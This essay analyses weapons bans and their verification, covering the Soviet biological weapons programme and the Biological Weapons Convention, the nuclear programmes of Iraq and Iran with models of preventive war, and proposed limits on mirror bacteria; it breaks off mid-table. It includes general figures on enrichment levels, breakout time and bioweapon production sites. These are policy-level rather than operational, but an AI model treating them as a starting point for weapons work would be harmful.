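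Members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Staff made the main decisions, which in effect created a new programme. They also told the Defence Ministry to plan how to use the weapons in war. Much of the research went to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. One of its programmes, code-named Ferment, dealt with weapons against people, and another, Ekology, with weapons against crops and farm animals. The effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

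The Soviet Union built a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was ready to produce tons of anthrax. Because such a factory can start production when ordered, its owner does not need to keep a large stock that a spy might find. Stepnogorsk violated the ban even when it was idle, because it was built to make weapons. The same readiness at a plant with a lawful purpose would count as a hedge.

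Much of this account rests on memory. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from former Soviet scientists and other witnesses than from declassified records. Biopreparat's scientists had heard some of the story from military colleagues, at work or while relaxing together. They are more reliable on what the laboratories did than on why the Politburo wanted it done.

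### An accident and a defector

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* notes that indignant denials can convince sympathetic observers even when the evidence is against them. Meselson and some other Western scientists found the meat story plausible. He could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the compound.

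The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect. A much better source appeared in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Convention, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow. Kremlin documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that the top Soviet leaders rebuffed them and debated how to handle the cover-up.

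In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued despite the Convention and promised to end it. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit biological sites. Teams visited some civilian laboratories and factories, but the three governments never agreed on terms for entering military ones, and the visits stopped within a few years. An American Prospect article discussing a draft Russian military doctrine of October 1999 reported that at least three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to the West.

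### Did Soviet officials think the Americans were cheating?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that some Soviet officials believed the United States had never ended its own biological weapons programme. Officials who believed this would have seen the Soviet violation as matching an American one.

American intelligence had encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert deception operation that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake by the United States" and think it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov’s Run*, had earlier raised the question of whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". (Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States.)

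The operation began before the ban, but its effects could easily have continued after the ban was in place. A Soviet analyst who had believed the false reports had reason to think Nixon's 1969 announcement was a cover story. The United States could hardly correct him without admitting to the deception and endangering the agents who had carried it out.

The visible changes at Fort Detrick would not have reassured him either. Nixon turned much of the site into a cancer research centre, but the army kept a defensive laboratory there. Soviet officials were themselves hiding weapons research behind a medical organisation, and they may have assumed that the Americans were doing the same.

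Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a hidden programme until December 1991, when he toured several American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans were cheating. If he is right, some Soviet officials sincerely believed in the American programme, while others found the claim useful.

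There are reasons to doubt that fear of American cheating was the main cause. The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, long before the deception. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), its military planners also intended to use plagues in an all-out war to kill the survivors after nuclear bombs had destroyed American cities, a purpose that had nothing to do with American germ weapons. Some Soviet biologists also wanted the money. Former participants credit Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, with persuading the leadership that the new genetics had military uses, at a time when Soviet biology was far behind the West.

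Alibek's tour is the nearest thing to a test of whether proof of American honesty would have changed the policy, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the armed forces might have kept them closed just to hide what they had done. On balance, though, fear of American cheating looks more like a justification that strengthened an existing programme than the reason for it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the Soviet Union would be closer to a state that builds weapons regardless of what its rival does than to one that builds them out of suspicion.

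### Why the United States and Britain did not match

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States protested in private, pressed for visits and worked on defences, but neither went back to making germ weapons. The United States later paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do other research, though The American Prospect raised the concern that some of the money might help create new weapons.

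The simplest explanation is that the reasoning of 1969 still held. Both countries could threaten nuclear retaliation for a germ attack, so falling behind in biological weapons put them at little disadvantage. Matching the Soviet programme would also have signalled to poorer countries that biological weapons were worth having after all.

But 1989 was an unusual time to learn of a violation. The Cold War was ending, Western governments did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years later. A government that discovered the same programme in a rising rival might have reacted differently.

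The 1980s are a better test, because relations were much worse and the United States already suspected the Soviet Union of cheating after Sverdlovsk. In 1987 the United States resumed making chemical weapons after an 18-year pause, citing the Soviet stockpile, but it did not resume making biological ones. This suggests that American leaders saw little value in germ weapons, even when they were generally willing to match Soviet weapons. The law may also have played a part, since treaties at the time allowed countries to make chemical weapons but not biological ones.

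The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but it reached the opposite conclusion about biological weapons. A weapon's strategic value therefore depends on what a government plans to do with it and on who advises that government. The Convention survived its largest known violation because the countries that complied did not think they had lost much. They might have left if they had thought biological weapons could decide a war.

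### Accusations with nobody to settle them

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, Russia says that it has ended the Soviet programme, but the United States continues to raise concerns about Russia's activities. In an April 2025 compliance report, the US State Department (2025) judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and it raised concerns about China and Iran. The Washington Times (2025) reported American concerns about Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins, which an American official said had "potential dual-use applications". The public versions of such findings include little of the intelligence behind them.

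Russia accuses the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and called a formal meeting of the Convention's members in September 2022 to press the charge. According to the American statement carried by Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*, the United States and Ukraine answered it in detail before delegations from 89 countries. The United Nations had said that it knew of no such programme, and Fluegel calls the Russian claims disinformation. But the Convention has no inspectors who could visit a laboratory and publish what they found, so even a false accusation can persist.

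### The American offer to verify with AI

Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Convention, which would have provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put defensive research and companies' trade secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off usually concerns military secrets, but here commercial secrets mattered too.

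The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the Convention's meetings for many years, writes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that some delegations had wanted to continue. Governments put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant". But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that his government published no plan.

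The fullest explanation came at an American event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, mostly described more modest uses. He said AI could help governments fill in the voluntary reports they exchange, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he did not mention AI when he turned to verification at the end of his speech.

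AI could plausibly improve detection. Fluegel suggests it could scan open sources for hints of covert programmes, though he says no expert expects it to solve the verification problem alone. It would still have to infer a laboratory's purpose from work that looks much the same whether or not it is for weapons, so it might raise many false alarms. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* warns that a cheat could also modify the same algorithms to defeat the monitoring.

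Fluegel thinks the speech mattered more as a political signal, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. The signal has been unclear since then. At the working group's session in August 2026, the American delegation raised questions about describing verification arrangements as "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

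### Five days left in Geneva

The working group had hoped to finish in December 2025 but ended that session with only about half of its draft report agreed. The annual meeting of all members followed and closed after one day because Russia objected to the procedure, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, including almost all of the passage on what verification talks might cover. But the draft would only set up another working group to develop verification measures, not create any inspectors. Delegates still disagreed about whether these measures could be legally binding. India wanted any measures to apply equally to every member, and Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the draft. Delegates can also withdraw their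 agreement to any passage if they fail to agree on the whole.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether the August session made enough progress for the group to finish on time. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members will consider the group's report at a conference in 2027, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

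## Iraq and Iran: force against a suspected crossing

The United States and Israel had nothing to gain from matching the suspected nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and most experts believe that Israel had some too. Both wanted to keep the advantage of facing enemies without a bomb, and building more of their own would not preserve it. They could rely on deterrence, as the United States had done with the Soviet Union, or try to stop Iraq and Iran from getting the bomb. They chose prevention, first through sanctions and sabotage and eventually through war.

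Iraq and Iran both gave up the right to nuclear weapons by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but the treaty does not bar them from enriching uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection.

### Why a government may attack without proof

Many theories of war hold that a state may attack a rival whose economy is growing fast, before the rival becomes too strong. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons. Economic growth just happens, but a rival can deter a decision. Their argument runs as follows:

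1. A state could build a weapon that would shift the balance of power sharply in its favour.
2. Its rival would go to war to prevent this only if the shift would hurt it more than the war.
3. If the rival can see the work reliably, it will attack as soon as the work begins. The state foresees this and does not start, so there is no war.
4. If the rival cannot see the work reliably, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact.
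5. The rival knows about this temptation and may attack without conclusive evidence.

On this account, a threat of war keeps the peace when states can see what the others are doing. Monteiro even claims, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, that peace "always prevails" when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent.

Suppose a rival would lose 10 if a suspect acquired the bomb, and a war that was certain to prevent this would cost 4. Attacking is worthwhile if the rival thinks there is more than a 4/10 chance that the suspect has a secret programme. Other values give different limits:

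| Loss if the suspect gets the bomb | Cost of war | Share of the loss that war prevents | The rival attacks if it puts the chance of a secret programme above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | All | No limit: it never attacks |
| 10 | 4 | All | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | All | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | Half | 80% |

When a government expects to lose little from a war, it may attack even if it thinks the suspect is probably innocent. With an expected loss of 1, an 11% chance of guilt is enough. If war would only delay the bomb, the government needs to be much more confident that the suspect is guilty.

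Two later models suggest that this kind of reasoning predicts too many wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. States must instead estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and their uncertainty makes war less likely. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state does not know whether a rising one is hostile. Limited containment, short of war, gives a hostile state less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In that model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the other's goals conflict with its own. This result is less reassuring about Iraq and Iran, because American leaders had regarded both governments as enemies for years.

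### Iraq after 1991

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq had possessed biological and chemical weapons and had come very close to building a nuclear one, without the United States realising how close it was.

Iraq kept cheating for several years. As Coe and Vaynman recount, it hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected after a family quarrel. But by 1996 it had suspended its programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American invasion of 2003, concluded that Iraq had no such weapons by then but had planned to resume work once sanctions ended. Iraq had also kept people with the necessary skills. It was therefore below the threshold, though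 its government hoped to cross it later.

#### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

While the United States was demanding inspections, it was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam had survived several uprisings and assassination attempts, so he had good reason to worry about what the inspectors might learn.

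Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But they were also his homes, and a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem because it was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

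This is strong evidence for the transparency–security trade-off, because it comes from private conversations and fits the pattern of obstruction. But Iraq kept its secrets mainly to help Saddam Hussein and his government survive. The country as a whole might have been safer with the inspectors inside.

#### How American intelligence reached the wrong answer

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security, but this did not change the main conclusion. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that these judgements rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programmes well before, so the agencies were not surprised to find no direct evidence of new ones.

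The reasoning was not absurd. Suppose two analysts each think there is a 60% chance that a country has a secret programme, and then a search finds nothing. If the first analyst thinks the search would have exposed 90% of real programmes, that analyst's estimate should fall to about 13%. If the second thinks it would have exposed only 20% of them, the estimate should fall to about 55%. With the starting values in the table above, the first analyst would advise against war and the second would advise in favour.

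Iraq's past cheating led analysts to start with a high estimate of the chance that it was cheating, and to discount any search that found nothing. Iraq could have overcome this suspicion only by allowing much more intrusive inspections, which Saddam considered too dangerous.

#### Could inspectors have prevented the war?

Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have "proved the negative" by showing that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman disagree, and think inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously for far less than the cost of a war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group satisfied the United States at modest cost, despite an insurgency.

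The Survey Group is an imperfect comparison because it worked in an occupied country whose former leaders were in prison or in hiding. Iraqi scientists had much less to fear from telling the truth and no longer had a regime's secrets to protect. The group's success shows that the facts could be discovered, but not that Saddam's government could have proved them while still in power.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections, avoiding war. The last months before the invasion cast some doubt on this. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away, and were able to enter a presidential palace. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less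 than two weeks later. Inspectors still had open questions about chemical and biological weapons, which more time might have settled. But removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so some American leaders might have wanted a war even if the inspectors had answered every question.

Iraq is still the clearest case of a ban that failed because suspicion of cheating continued after the cheating had stopped. The case is weaker evidence that ending the suspicion alone would have saved the ban.

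### The year of warning in the 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that set a threshold whose crossing would be easier to see. The NPT already banned an Iranian bomb. The agreement also restricted Iran's production of enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions.

The negotiators organised the limits around "breakout time", meaning how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning that uranium into a working weapon would probably take at least several more months. A breakout time of one year would therefore give other countries more than a year of warning if inspectors noticed at once, but much less if Iran used a secret plant.

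Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing the rest, which is mostly uranium-238. The table shows how much uranium holds one kilogram of uranium-235 at each level of enrichment:

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium that holds 1 kg of it |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural uranium) | about 140 kg |
| 3.67% (the limit in the 2015 deal) | 27 kg |
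| 60% (the highest level Iran later produced in quantity) | 1.7 kg |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1.1 kg |

A country that has reached 60% has already removed nearly all the unwanted uranium, so the last step to weapons grade is short.

American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time was two or three months before the deal. The main limits were meant to extend it to about a year:

- For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It had installed about 19,000.
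- For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to that level.
- For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

The permitted stock contained only about 7 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran would have had to make most of that amount from natural uranium, using a quarter of its centrifuges. Iran also agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium, the other material for a bomb.

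Inspectors could monitor the enrichment plants continuously and track uranium from the mines onwards. If they suspected an undeclared site, Iran could negotiate over access, but the deal's procedure was supposed to settle any dispute within 24 days. Being able to negotiate gave Iran some protection for its military secrets. Critics thought the delay also gave it time to remove evidence of small-scale work.

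### The American withdrawal and what Iran did next

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He complained that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it openly exceeded those on its stock of enriched uranium and on its level of enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after an act of sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. It also reduced the inspectors' access. In July 2024 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

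The 2015 deal collapsed because the United States withdrew most of Iran's reward for complying while Iran was still complying, not because of secret cheating. With little left to lose, Iran then enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limit as a hedge, but did not cross the NPT's threshold.

Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, the stock would have contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that, by the IAEA's own measure, the stock was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

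### What inspectors found and what governments claimed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations to inspectors. After years of investigation by the agency, Iran had still not explained traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined.

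Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have one within months. In March, however, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, ElBaradei's successor as head of the IAEA, said during the attacks that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Iran said, as it always had, that its programme was peaceful.

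The IAEA and Western governments agree that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Grossi has warned that Iran's uranium stock could be enough for ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has but not whether its leaders intend to use it for a weapon, and Israel and the United States attacked largely over the question of intent.

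This fits the last step of Debs and Monteiro's argument, in which a rival attacks without conclusive evidence. The earlier steps fit less well. Iran expanded its enrichment in full view of inspectors for several years, although the threat of attack should have deterred it. One explanation is that no single increase seemed worth a war. Another is that war with Iran became less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, whose large rocket arsenal had threatened Israel, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. In the table of war costs, these changes would lower the level of suspicion at which Israel was willing to attack.

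### After the strikes

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating, and ended inspections there. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or told them what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of this uranium remains at one site, but it can no longer check.

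Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in 2025. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, notes that Iran has not told inspectors exactly where it is.

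The strikes therefore reduced both Iran's capacity to produce material and other countries' ability to track its program. Before the strikes, inspectors were supposed to verify this kind of material every month. By Debs and Monteiro's argument, a government that cannot see whether its rival has resumed work has more reason to attack again.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, the day after the press reported that the IAEA could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were among the targets, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The IAEA suspended all inspections in Iran that month. In June, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had resumed them only at Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

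The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026 and a memorandum of understanding in June. Under the memorandum, Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution would have lengthened Iran's breakout time by reversing some of its enrichment. But the agreement soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

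#### The position in December 2026

In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against and can veto any action by the Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran replied that it was willing to accept inspections again, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Its ambassador said the attacks had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". The four Western governments answered that the IAEA saw no technical reason to stay away.

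In November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, gave a different reason for refusing. The New Arab's *Third US aircraft carrier arrives, Iran says tankers hit mines* quotes him as saying that the request for access was probably "aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry". An inspector's report that a tunnel had survived would indeed have shown the United States where to aim next. Iran may also be hiding uranium. It would refuse in either case, so the refusal is weak evidence for either explanation. The suspicion still rests on much more than presumption, because Iran, unlike Iraq in 2002, is known to have had a large stock of nearly weapons-grade material.

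Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the NPT, which a member can do with three months' notice. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports that the government has not changed its official policy of renouncing nuclear weapons. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, has called withdrawal a "necessity" for deterring attacks, according to *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, from the Romanian outlet Gândul. Iranian leaders have not made a final decision, and the threat to leave may partly be a bargaining tactic. But Iran's enemies attacked even though it stayed below the NPT's threshold, so its politicians may conclude that restraint brings no protection.

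President Trump said in early December that the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran because its naval blockade was putting enough pressure on Iran, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. A few days later, he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News. He has also said that Iran has been unable to do anything with the nuclear sites that the United States "wiped out". Inspectors cannot confirm this, and he has named another site, Pickaxe Mountain, as the target if American attacks resume.

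By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb. The attacks may have prevented it from building one, or Iran might never have decided to. We can't know what would have happened over the last 18 months without the attacks, and the loss of inspections makes it hard to tell how long they delayed Iran's nuclear program.

### Saudi Arabia's promise to match

An Iranian bomb could also lead other countries to build their own. In March 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In September 2023 he told Fox News that if Iran got one, Saudi Arabia would need one too, for its security and for the balance of power in the region.

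He said Saudi Arabia would match Iran only if Iran actually got a bomb, so these statements did not commit Saudi Arabia to act on suspicion. They also warned Iran that a bomb would bring it less advantage than it hoped, and gave the United States another reason to stop Iran or to offer Saudi Arabia more protection.

Saudi Arabia would struggle to carry out the threat quickly. It has no known enrichment plant and would need years to build its own programme unless another country helped. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. If Saudi leaders believed Pakistan would protect them, they would have less need for a bomb, but neither country has published terms that promise nuclear protection.

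### Why most capable countries have not built a bomb

Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, which suggests that matching a rival's weapons is far from automatic. North Korea is a harder test. It left the NPT in 2003 and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006. Japan and South Korea are within reach of its missiles and have advanced nuclear industries, but neither has built a bomb in response.

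The most common explanation is their alliance with the United States, which has promised to defend them and could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. In the worked example of a trust dilemma, this promise makes being left behind less dangerous. The United States has also used these relationships to apply pressure, since an ally that built a bomb risked losing American protection. It pushed South Korea to abandon a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and it stopped work in Taiwan in the same decade and again in 1988.

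Alliances cannot explain every case. Sweden was not in an alliance when it gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s. A nuclear programme would have taken money from its ordinary armed forces, and many Swedes opposed it. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, when its leaders no longer saw much use for them. The wars near its borders were ending, and its white minority government was preparing to give up power.

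In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, each worried by the other's nuclear programme, set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to plants in the other. This is close to the textbook remedy for a trust dilemma. It worked between two countries that had recently returned to civilian rule and had no serious territorial dispute, so neither had much to fear from what the inspectors might learn. But Iraq and the United States were in nearly the opposite position.

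Some scholars give more weight to norms, the shared belief that acquiring nuclear weapons is wrong or disreputable. Japan's experience of atomic attack has made many of its voters hostile to the bomb. But Japan also has an American security guarantee, so its restraint cannot show whether norms or the guarantee matters more. Sweden and South Africa are better evidence that norms or cost can matter without an ally's protection, though neither faced a hostile neighbour that was about to acquire a bomb.

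Many of the 40 countries have also never had an enemy against which a bomb would be useful. They would probably have stayed below the threshold without a treaty, so not all 40 are tests of the NPT.

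## Mirror bacteria: a proposed limit where the expected advantage is small

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, might infect people, animals and crops everywhere, including in the country that released them. If so, a government has little to gain by making them, whereas a country that builds nuclear or biological weapons can hope to hurt its enemy more than itself. A ban on mirror bacteria should then be easier to maintain than a ban on other weapons.

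Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

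### The warning of December 2024

Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) urged in a short *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including the United States and China, and some had spent years working towards a mirror cell. Adamala had been one of four lead researchers on an American government grant for mirror cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

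Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and amoebae that normally limit bacterial populations would probably struggle to attack mirror bacteria for the same reason, and most antibiotics would not work. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep causing new infections. WHO thinks that scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

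Scientists could design mirror bacteria to need a nutrient that exists only in laboratories. But two of the authors argue in Think Global Health that someone else could remove this safeguard. The *Science* article opposed even contained versions.

Nobody can test these fears on a living mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that one would be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article. These are reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, but they don't make the bacteria more useful.

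The main proposed use of mirror bacteria is to make mirror molecules, which can serve as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. WHO expects that advances in chemistry could supply enough of these molecules without a living cell. It also estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. An 80,000 Hours interview with James Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* article, gives a rough cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

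### Many statements and few rules

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar warning in February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris that June. Others followed in Manchester and, according to KZ24, in Singapore in September 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that Smith directs, asked the American National Academies to hold a workshop on governing the technical milestones on the way to a mirror bacterium.

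UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to the news site ECOticias. In *Mirror Life*, a brief that BBC Science Focus dates to March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argued for measures such as a global forum to define "red lines". GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the British government has promised to work on the risks. It also reports that NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, neither of which speaks for its government, jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created".

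None of these statements is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, for example, refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to the automated news digest Particle News. The clearest official rule so far is a U.S. rule from July 2026 that withholds federal funding from such work.

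The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported in February 2026 that the people who wrote the warning do not believe any researchers are now trying to make mirror bacteria. No inspectors check this. Mint credits the halt to five conditions: the researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, the field was small, its pioneers were willing to abandon their own work, no investors had put money into it, and no state had staked its competitive position on being first. Mint thinks all five were necessary, but one case cannot show that. Researchers have also given up little so far, since nobody could have finished a mirror bacterium by now.

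### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants to allow work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and to forbid making a living mirror cell. They disagree about the work in between. WHO reports that some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so mirror versions might help drug developers as well as anyone trying to build a mirror cell. An article in Think Global Health predicts that some limits on complete mirror genomes will be necessary, but says it is unclear what the rules should be or who could enforce them.

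Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The narrowest ban would cover only the living cell and would have almost no effect on medicine. But laboratories could then legally complete every step except the last, leaving little warning time. Banning earlier steps would give more warning but forbid some useful chemistry. The Straits Times article also calls for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which could reveal suspicious work but would not settle which steps to ban.

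### The four outcomes when release harms everyone

In the four-outcome game, suspicion leads a party to cross the threshold only if it would be better off crossing when its rival has crossed too. Nuclear weapons can meet this condition because a country that has them can deter an attack. Mirror bacteria probably could not, because a country that made its own would be just as exposed to its rival's and would add a second laboratory from which they could escape.

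The first row below gives values for a government that reasons this way. The other two change its beliefs.

| | Mutual restraint | Crossing alone | Both cross | Left behind | The government crosses if it puts the chance of cheating above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release would harm everyone | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No limit: it never crosses |
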